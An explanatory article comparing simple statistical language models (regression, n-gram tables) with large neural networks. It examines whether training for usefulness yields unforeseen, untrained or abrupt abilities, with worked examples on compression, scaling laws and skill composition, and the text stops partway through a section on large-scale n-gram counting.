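# Whether useful AI tools can develop unforeseen capabilities, and how large models differ from simple statistical models

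## What simple statistical models are and what counts as an unforeseen capability

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to answer questions, write programs or carry out tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, these systems have turned out to do many things that no programmer wrote into them. People have asked whether a system trained to be useful at one thing can acquire abilities that its designers neither planned nor predicted, and whether these models do anything that simple statistical models do not. They disagree partly because writers use the words "simple", "statistical" and "emergent" to mean different things.

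### Regression and word counts

Linear regression is one of the simplest statistical models. It predicts a number, such as the price of a flat, from a formula like price = a + b × floor area. A computer picks the a and b that minimize the total squared error on past sales. The result is easy to read because b is the extra price per square metre. A simple statistical model is one that stays readable in this way. A person chooses its form, and each of its few kinds of parameter (the adjustable numbers, here a and b) has a direct meaning.

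The simplest models of language work by counting. An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often that word followed the previous n−1 words in some body of text, so a trigram model (n = 3) looks two words back. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, demonstrate the method for pairs of words on a text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The same text will do for trigrams. Put two start markers in front of each sentence, so that the first word has something before it, and an end marker after it. Each probability is then a ratio of counts:

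P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

The pair "I am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so the model gives each continuation a probability of 1/2. Most of the model fits in a small table.

| Previous two items | Next item, with its probability |
|---|---|
| start, start | I (2/3), Sam (1/3) |
| start, I | am (1/2), do (1/2) |
| start, Sam | I (1) |
| Sam, I | am (1) |
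| I, am | Sam (1/2), end (1/2) |
| am, Sam | end (1) |

The seven remaining pairs all come from the third sentence and have one continuation each. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its continuations, so "I am Sam" gets 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. Following every path through the table shows that the model can produce exactly five sentences. Three are the originals, and the other two, "I am" and "Sam I am Sam", are not sentences of the text, though the model gives each of them a probability of 1/6 as well. Even a table of counts can therefore produce sentences that nobody put into it, although here a reader can list them all beforehand by hand.

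The weakness of counting is that it treats word sequences missing from the text as impossible. "I like ham" gets probability zero because "like" never follows "I" in the text, although all three words occur there. Ten different words allow 1,000 three-word sequences, and this text contains eight of them. More text only partly solves the problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trigrams, while a text of a trillion words, the size of the one behind Google's published five-word counts, can contain at most 10¹² different ones, under one per cent. Most of the missing trigrams are gibberish, but many are good English. The shortage gets worse when a model uses longer sequences. Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 words, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that only six different words follow "It cannot be" in them, so a four-word model that generates this phrase soon copies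 a line of *King John*.

The usual fix is smoothing, which moves a little probability from sequences that occurred in the text to those that did not. The simplest method adds one to every count. "Slippers" then gets some probability after "ruby" even if the phrase never appears in the text, but it gets the same probability as every other word that never followed "ruby". Adding one also distorts the counts of sequences that did occur. In a collection of 9,332 restaurant queries, it cut the effective count of "want to" from 608 to 238. Better smoothing methods also distribute the probability by a rule that a person wrote.

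N-gram models were still useful. In a speech recogniser, an n-gram model can favour "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish". Jurafsky and Martin hold that the best way to evaluate a language model is to measure how well it works in an application, for example by running the recogniser once with each of two candidate models and comparing the accuracy of the transcripts. By the same principle, a useful tool is a system that people build for a stated purpose and judge by how well it serves that purpose. It is easy to say which abilities fall outside a speech recogniser's purpose. But a chatbot is meant to help with nearly anything a user may ask, so almost no ability falls outside its purpose, and an unforeseen capability has to be defined as one that its designers did not predict.

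### From counts to neural networks

A neural language model replaces the table with a long calculation. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A rare surname, for example, becomes several common fragments. Each token on the list has its own row of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses further numbers to transform them through multiplication, addition and nonlinear functions. The last layer converts the result into a probability for every token on the list. The parameters are all the numbers in the vectors and layers that training can change.

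Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose characteristic part is attention. For each position in a text, attention uses the vectors to compute how relevant each earlier position is, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their relevance. The network computes these proportions afresh for each text. Take the unfinished sentence "The keys that the caretaker left on the table". A trigram model uses only "the table" to predict the next word, and may well favour "was". With attention, the calculation can also use "keys", eight words back from the gap, and favour "were". Vectors also ease the shortage of examples, because tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so sentences about green eggs affect the probabilities for boiled ones.

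Training begins with random parameters and a score called the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N positions. With natural logarithms, a token that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that had 0.01 adds 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower L. The training program makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text.

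This formula also applies to models that are not neural networks. The three-sentence trigram model has a loss of 0.45 on "I am Sam" and an infinite loss on "I like ham". Ratios of counts give the lowest L that any trigram model can reach on the text they were counted from, so counting is a form of training too. Jurafsky and Martin report a closely related measure, perplexity, which equals e raised to the power L. They trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used only word frequencies, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two. These correspond to losses of 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69.

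Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, they adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on very large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and developers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from human raters who choose the better of two answers. Developers commonly turn the raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 under which raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores. Pretrained models learn only to predict the next word, as is commonly said of all these systems,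 but nearly every product that people use has also been trained for other goals.

### Statistical, but not simple

Formally, a statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters, and fitting the model to data selects one of them. Large language models and trigram tables both fit that description equally well. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, classes large language models as statistical models because they depend heavily on data and generate text by random sampling. Su is arguing for the relevance of his own discipline, but the formal classification doesn't depend on his argument. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, even propose a definition of "large language model" that includes n-gram models. Under their definition, a model must represent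 and generate text, be pretrained on at least about a billion tokens, and be used for other tasks. N-gram counts from the Google Books collection would meet these criteria.

The complaint that a chatbot is "just statistics" is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot is simple, which is what people disagree about. Size is a poor guide to simplicity. A full trigram table for 50,000 words has more than a hundred times as many cells as a network with a trillion parameters, yet each cell just records how often one word follows two others. The individual parameters of a trained network can't be read this way. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes them as billions or trillions of random-seeming numbers.

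The designers of such a network specify its architecture, training data and objective. Trained models also come to reflect facts and rules that the designers did not enter. CSET's examples include the fact that apples grow on trees and the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object. Training finds the parameter values, which determine the procedures the network carries out. CSET's explainer calls the resulting abilities "discovered, not designed".

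The slope and intercept of a linear regression, like the weights of a large network, are fitted to data rather than set by hand. But the designer of a simple model can state its limits before training. A linear regression with one input can only fit a straight line, whatever the data, and a trigram model can't use a word three places back, however much text it is trained on. Nobody can derive a comparable list of limits from the specification of a large network, because sufficiently large networks can approximate practically any function.

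Designers still influence a model's abilities by choosing its training data. Su notes that models trained on a larger share of computer code tend to program better. When a model does badly in some area, developers often collect or write more data for it, which Rogers and Luccioni regard as another way for human knowledge to enter the model. But designers have no inventory of what the data contain, because nobody has read the trillions of words in a modern training set.

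### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on language models tend to call any ability a model gains through training "emergent". The physicist Philip Anderson used the idea of emergence in 1972 for properties that appear when many parts act together, and John Hopfield applied it to networks of simple artificial neurons in 1982. The meaning has since broadened in work on language models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, record a use that covers every capability a model develops implicitly while it learns to predict the next token. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four senses in use, two of them nearly opposite: a property that a model has without explicit training for it, and a property that it learned from its training data. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, complain that the field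 applies the word both to sudden jumps in test scores and to abilities that appear without explicit training, and that little of this matches any technical meaning.

It is better to name three kinds of ability separately. An untrained ability is one that no part of the training aimed to produce. An abrupt ability is near zero in smaller models, or earlier in training, and then rises sharply. An unforeseen ability is one that the designers did not predict before they observed it. Whether an ability is untrained can be found by examining the training, and whether it is abrupt by looking at how scores change with model size or training time. Whether it is unforeseen depends on what particular people expected at a particular date. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) similarly classes discontinuity as an objective feature of a system and unpredictability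 as a feature that concerns the investigator.

Capabilities that a model wasn't specifically trained for are often also unanticipated, so people treat the two properties as one. But a capability can have one property without the other. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a capability with both: it could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Stanford researchers wrote in 2021 that this was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

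ChatGPT wasn't trained to play chess, but its early attempts at the game were not hard to foresee. OpenAI offered it as a conversational assistant, yet it produced plausible-looking moves, many of them illegal. Rogers and Luccioni think this was to be expected because the Web contains so many records of chess games.

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an ability that appears abruptly. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. According to CSET, a later team could predict the jump using a score that gives credit for nearly correct answers, but they devised that score only after the jump was known. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such jumps. An ordinary computer program gives a clearer example of a jump that surprises nobody. Krakauer and colleagues mention one that fails until the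 programmer adds its final control loop, and then works.

Forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley provide an example of an unforeseen ability that models were trained for and that may have developed gradually. CSET recounts that participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The tasks were public and researchers were already working on them, so the forecasters misjudged the pace of progress toward a known goal. The example is a little weaker because the forecasters had not designed the systems, but unlike most stories of surprise, it rests on predictions written down in advance. Su is probably right that very few researchers in 2018 expected next-word prediction to yield anything like understanding, but that remark was made in hindsight.

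Rogers and Luccioni would set a much stricter standard for "untrained", requiring that the model had no exposure to data that could have taught it the ability. They knew of no ability that anyone had shown to meet this standard, and of no method for tracing an output to the evidence in the training text. Such tracing remains difficult for commercial systems because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Su writes in a January 2026 revision that even developers who release their models almost never disclose what went into the data. The objection is strong against claims that abilities arise from nothing, but much weaker against the claim that tools can surprise their makers. Rogers and Luccioni joke that, if "emergent" merely means that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web. They thereby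 accept that a designer who does not know what the data contain can fail to predict an ability that the data fully explain.

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has a stricter sense of "emergence" that requires neither surprise nor a jump. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate it with fluids. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass predict its flow without them. Emergence in this sense needs a small set of higher-level variables that predict the system's behaviour and make the fine detail unnecessary. They add five conditions, some of which should hold:

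- adding more generic parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through a rapid change of state;
- it makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it acquires new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- what it gained on one task serves it on others.

McKenzie also denies that a jump is enough. Water's density changes suddenly when it boils, but liquid and gas do not differ in kind, and the right changes in temperature and pressure can turn one into the other without a jump. His test is novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a lump of gold is shiny, though a single gold atom is not.

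How much of what a language model can do counts as emergent depends heavily on the definition. For CSET, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's structure and training procedure. Krakauer and colleagues object that engineers also build systems with useful higher-level variables and seldom call them emergent, because the builders intended the result. Training on a vast body of human text resembles this kind of engineering, so good performance alone cannot establish emergence, and researchers also have to examine the inside of the network. Their nearest candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider it a possible case of emergence, not a settled one, and it did not involve making the model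 larger. Their five conditions concern how a model produces an ability, so an ability that relied only on a huge collection of memorised cases could fail all five and still surprise the model's designers.

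## Theory: why training for one use could produce other abilities

The case for expecting unforeseen abilities in useful tools rests on four claims:

- The designers of a trained system choose an objective, and training finds the procedure that meets it.
- Beyond a certain point, a language model can't predict text better without capturing something of the processes that produced the text.
- Mechanisms learned in this way also work on other tasks.
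- Designers test only for the abilities they think of.

If all four claims are true, a system trained for one purpose will sometimes have abilities that nobody looked for. The claim about objectives is close to a description of how machine learning works. The claims about prediction and transfer combine mathematics with guesses about what networks learn, and the claim about testing is about what people do.

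### An objective is not a procedure

Training produces the procedures inside a neural network, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) calls the outcome "creation without understanding". Havlík admits that the phrase exaggerates, because people build these networks on purpose and know exactly what each artificial neuron does. But in practice they can't work out the abilities of the whole network from those simple operations. If the operations were all linear, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, and its limits would be as easy to state as a regression's.

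Havlík also cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with random ones. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. This sensitivity is weaker evidence for unpredictable abilities than it looks, because two networks can differ in nearly every parameter and still do the same things. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models from four families through pretraining. The models picked up simple skills in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, even though they differed in size and training data.

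### Why better prediction is better compression

An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that a model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, narrows it to a part whose length is the current length times the token's probability.

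For example, the trigram model of three sentences gives "I" a probability of 2/3 as the first word, so the interval shrinks to 0–2/3. "Am" halves it to 0–1/3, and "Sam" halves it again to 0–1/6. The end marker is certain, so it doesn't change the interval. The sender then transmits the shortest string of binary digits whose range fits inside the interval, which is 000, covering the numbers from 0 to 1/8. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover "I am Sam". The message takes three bits, while the ideal is log₂ 6, or about 2.58.

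The training loss is the same quantity in different units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits per token. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore treats learning to compress text well as equivalent to language modelling. This equivalence is a mathematical identity that holds for any kind of model.

Claude Shannon worked out the link between probability and code length in 1948. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter needed to encode it most efficiently. Shannon estimated it by having people guess the next letter of a text, since speakers of a language already know much about its statistics. When they had long stretches of preceding text, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Others later treated compression as a measure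 of learning or even of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this idea from Rissanen's 1978 work on description length, through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test, to the Hutter Prize, which has rewarded the compression of Wikipedia since 2006.

Predicting text well can require knowledge that isn't in the words themselves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that continuing a conversation between two physicists requires knowing a good deal of physics. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses an old example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen. If the next sentence depends on who feared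 violence, the prediction loss would be one bit higher for a model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators than for the reader.

Such errors hardly show in the total loss, because most of it comes from the free choices that writers make, which no model can predict. Arora and Goyal quote a formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

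L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.61 estimates the part of the total that no model can remove. For a very large N, raising D from 10¹¹ to 10¹² lowers the total by 8%, from about 1.95 to 1.79, but it lowers the removable part by nearly half, from 0.34 to 0.18. A small change in the total can therefore accompany a large change in what the model gets right.

None of this proves that lower loss *requires* a model of physics or of city councils. A network can also lower its loss by storing more phrases or by learning which answers are common, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts.

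### A table of sums or a rule for adding

In arithmetic, storing every answer takes far more space than modelling the procedure. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table for adding any two of them needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits, a rule for carrying, and the instruction to work from right to left. For four-digit numbers, the table grows to 81 million entries, while the rules stay the same. This is why Michaud and colleagues, using the example "2534 + 7261 =", call memorisation highly inefficient for large enough numbers.

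The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998. A model that treats all 1,799 possible answers as equally likely has a prediction loss of log₂ 1,799, or about 10.8 bits, on each sum. Learning the rule for addition would eliminate this loss for every sum, whereas memorizing a table would eliminate it only for the sums in the table.

The table is still sometimes the better choice. Rissanen's approach adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to encode the data with its help. Suppose writing down the rule takes 10,000 bits. At 10.8 bits per entry, a table is then shorter for any text with fewer than about 925 different sums, such as one that repeats a few hundred familiar sums. The rule is shorter for a text with a hundred thousand different sums.

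Ordinary training, however, does not penalise a model for its length, and a network with a hundred billion parameters has room for all 810,000 answers. In practice, a steady supply of new sums favours the rule over a table of memorised answers. Arora and Goyal note that developers often train on each piece of text only once or a few times, so sums that are missing from the table keep appearing. If developers instead train many times on a small collection, the table can bring the training loss as low as the rule can.

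The rarity of such sums also makes a network less likely to learn the rule. If their answers make up one token in a million, perfect addition lowers the average loss by at most 0.0000075, and small improvements on common words will lower it more. Training also proceeds in small steps, and each stored answer helps at once, whereas half a carrying procedure may not help at all. We can't tell from theory which of these pressures will be strongest in a given network, though researchers have found small networks that learned procedures for arithmetic.

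### Do the learned mechanisms work elsewhere?

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the link between prediction and compression to test whether training on text transfers to other kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on text, with arithmetic coding to compress photographs and recorded speech. They fed it the raw data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, without changing its parameters. They compared it with standard compression programs and with small transformers they had trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

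| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, a text model compressed images better than a program made for them. The small transformer predicted Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the photographs, so skill at predicting one kind of text does not always transfer to other data. Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning, in which the large model adapts to each piece of data as it processes it. They think Chinchilla's training text probably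 didn't include images or sound encoded as characters, but they don't rule it out.

This is a good example of an untrained ability, but a modest one. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and a predictor that is good at spotting local regularities could exploit that without representing anything about the objects in the picture. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the 8.3% figure for Wikipedia may partly reflect memory.

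The percentages also leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and each test set was one gigabyte. When Delétang and colleagues counted the parameters as part of the compressed file, the photographs came to 14,048% of their original size. A model that large can store many tables, so good compression of this kind doesn't by itself show that training has found short rules.

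### Skills that arrive one at a time

The average loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet some abilities appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues offered an explanation of how both could happen together. It has three assumptions:

- Predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and a model either has each item or lacks it.
- Models acquire the items in order of usefulness, with the most useful first.
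- The probability that a token calls for the k-th item is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive number α.

In the simplest version each token depends on one skill. The loss on that token is b before the model has the skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + c · n^−α

where p_k is the probability that a token needs skill k, and c is a constant. The approximation works because the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k beyond n is about n^−α/α. Each skill arrives in a single step, but there are so many steps, and the later ones are so small, that the average looks smooth. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the removable loss falls as N^−α.

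The amount of training data can also be the limit. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the removable loss falls more slowly, as D^(−α/(α+1)), because each further skill is rarer than the last and it takes more text to supply enough examples.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others (α = 0.4). In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits included an odd number of ones. As networks and data sets grew, the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law. On individual subtasks, however, the networks went from failure to success at particular scales. The team built the data to fit the assumptions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether ordinary text has the same structure.

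The evidence from real language models was mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in a family of models called Pythia. Under their theory, halving the removable loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills. Some tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, but predictions for most tokens improved gradually across several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on many skills. The researchers concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and they say the assumption that skills are separate is probably their riskiest.

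They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters they would change in a small model. In one group, the next token always continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The team puts its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is a weak test.

Later work explains the smooth loss curve without assuming that skills arrive one by one, so the curve is not evidence that they do. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from assumptions about the data, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does not use the idea of skills. It predicts how loss falls with more data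 from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two collections.

Researchers still use the skill theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to work out how much a bigger model helps when text is scarce, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why network designs that can express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale. The theory's main implication for unforeseen abilities is that when a model learns a skill depends on how often that skill helps predict the training text, regardless of whether the designers want it.

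### Combinations that nobody has seen

Arora and Goyal ask how a model could handle combinations of skills that never appeared in its training text. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that errors on those questions closely track the part of the loss that a better model could remove. They rely on measurements such as the Chinchilla formula to show that this loss falls on new text as models grow.

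The core of the proof is a counting argument. If a model makes errors on a fraction θ of the pieces, and the pieces are joined in pairs, then at most a fraction 2θ of the pairs contain an error. When a larger model trained on more data halves θ, pairs fail no more often than single pieces did before. Each pair draws on twice as many skills, which can be treated as a random collection of skill pairs. A theorem about random networks limits how much the errors can concentrate on a few skills, and its guarantee for single skills now also holds for pairs. Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the removable loss. Each such increase therefore doubles the size of the skill sets the guarantee covers, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four and eight.

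The number of possible skill combinations grows very fast. Arora and Goyal take 10,000 skills in sets of eight, which gives around 10³² combinations, far more than any collection of text could contain. The result is less certain with smaller numbers. A thousand skills taken four at a time make about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ sets, while ten trillion tokens, cut into pieces of 1,000, make 10¹⁰ pieces. If each piece used exactly four skills, at least three quarters of the sets would be missing from the text. But a piece that uses eight skills contains 70 different sets of four, so a large collection of such pieces might cover most of the sets.

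The theorem is narrower than this arithmetic may suggest. It applies only to text of the same general kind as the training data, and it covers most combinations of skills without identifying which ones. It also assumes that texts mix skills at random, whereas in real texts calculus appears with physics more often than with cookery. Most importantly, the proof assumes, based on measured scaling laws, that networks can handle new text. It shows how that ability must spread over skills and combinations, but doesn't explain why networks have it.

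Experiments with small models suggest that a model can have two skills without being able to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trained models on individual skills and then tested them on two in succession. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar material in the prompt was causing the failures, so they retrained each skill with distracting words inserted, but median accuracy on the combinations was still only 0.3%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100% on every skill alone but a median of 0% on the pairs.

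Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles gave a better result. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or an extension of it, from this stage of training. The model learned to solve such puzzles anyway. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on puzzles with three and four numbers, also solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles at least once when given 32 attempts at each. Its pretraining text may well have contained expressions like A/B + C, so the pattern may have been new only to the reinforcement learning stage.

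These results are compatible with Arora and Goyal's theorem, which assumes that ordinary text already requires several skills at once. A model that learns each skill in isolation gets no practice using them together.

### What designers test and what buyers reward

The number of combinations also limits testing. At a thousand tests a second, trying each of the 4.1 × 10¹⁰ combinations once would take almost 16 months. Designers can instead test a random sample, which gives a good estimate of average performance but can miss an ability that depends on a rare combination. They can also search for a particular unwanted ability once somebody has suggested it. Almost by definition, designers test only for what they think of, and how much this matters depends on how many people are looking and how widely they search.

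Commercial pressure affects the range of things designers build systems to do. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen compared tools, which only supply information or advice, with agents, which act on their own. He argued that agents are worth more to buyers because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents should become more capable, since they can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and how to keep learning. A company that kept its systems passive would then lose customers to one that sold agents.

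The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that bounded services could meet the same demand. People want particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing a part. A separate system could do each job within a fixed budget of time and resources, and developing new services could itself be a service. Together, the services would cover a broad range of tasks without any single system needing to pursue open-ended goals of its own.

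Much of the disagreement depends on cost. If broad training also improves performance on narrow jobs, using one general model for many services is cheaper than building a separate system for each. Drexler's limits would then apply to each service's task and permissions, but the underlying model would still have abilities that the service never uses.

Unforeseen abilities are more likely to come from training that rewards finished work than from demand for breadth, because designers generally know about the abilities that customers ask for. Rewarding finished work leaves the method open, so it can strengthen intermediate skills that no customer asked for, such as finding missing information or getting around an error.

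### Form without meaning

Critics of this reasoning dispute that a system can learn what lies behind text from the text alone. In a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this relation because it sees only one side of it.

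They illustrated the point with a very intelligent octopus. It taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and becomes good at predicting their messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, and it handles small talk well. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with any objects.

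In a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the position its best-known name by calling such a model a "stochastic parrot". They argued that it stitches together words and phrases from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent text.

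Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, have since applied the argument to reasoning from an effect to its likely cause, such as seeing a wet lawn and concluding that it rained. They argue that language models produce plausible explanations of this kind because people wrote explanations into the training text. A model asked who first walked on the Moon outputs "Neil Armstrong" as the statistically likely continuation. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers just as readily. Telling a model to work step by step improves its results because written-out steps often accompany correct solutions in the text. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model doesn't check its explanation against the world unless it is connected to another system that does.

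The astrology example shows that training on text rewards whatever helps to predict that text, true or false. But the argument is less effective against unforeseen abilities. If the octopus could keep up a convincing correspondence, that would be a remarkable and probably unexpected ability, whether or not it understood a word. Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Many current models also learn from images, or from tests that run the programs they write, and these provide some of the connection to things outside language that form alone lacks.

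The description "it predicts text" also doesn't specify how a model makes its predictions. For a common sentence, the likely continuation may be the one that occurs most often in the training text. But the training text may never contain "2534 + 7261 =", and a model must still assign probabilities to what comes next. A trigram model then uses a smoothing rule that a person wrote, while a large network uses something it learned in training, which could be a crude association or a working procedure for addition. Researchers can test for the difference with problems unlike those in the training text, on which crude associations should fail.

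### Which abilities, and when

Neither skill theory identifies in advance which abilities a model will develop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but nobody has a list of such skills or knows how often each would help. Liu and colleagues object that existing methods find the supposed skills only after training, and that a person often wouldn't recognise the results as skills. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory can't predict how fast a model will improve within a particular field, such as mathematics. They add that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in how well they perform language tasks. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore leave some uncertainty about abilities.

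Liu and colleagues measured the order in which models learn tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and the extraction of facts from a passage, with multi-step arithmetic coming late. Models mostly learned the chained tasks after the simple tasks that made them up. Using similarities between the models' internal representations of the tasks, the team could predict the learning curve of a chained task that they had left out, and accounted for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The shared order held across models only when the team counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy, not when they used a share of each model's best score. The method also covers only tasks that the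 researchers thought to test.

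## Comparisons with simple statistical models on the same data

N-gram models fail mainly because most word sequences never occur in their training text. Large networks train on trillions of tokens, so some of their advantage could come from more data rather than a better method. Several teams have therefore trained n-gram models on as much text as a modern network gets, or applied networks to the kind of problem that simple models were made for.

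### Counting at full scale

Google built a counting model of modern size eleven years before the first GPT. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used up to two trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams. Careful smoothing is expensive at that scale, so they introduced a cheap method that they called Stupid Backoff. For trigrams it works like this:

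S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂) if the sequence occurs, and otherwise 0.4 × S(w₃ | w₂)

If the shorter sequence is missing too, the rule uses the word's overall frequency, multiplied by 0.4 again. In the three-sentence text about Sam and the green eggs, "ham" is one word in 14, so its score after "I like" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/14, or about 0.011, instead of zero. The scores don't add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities. But as the amount of text grew, the results approached those of Kneser–Ney smoothing, a much more careful method.

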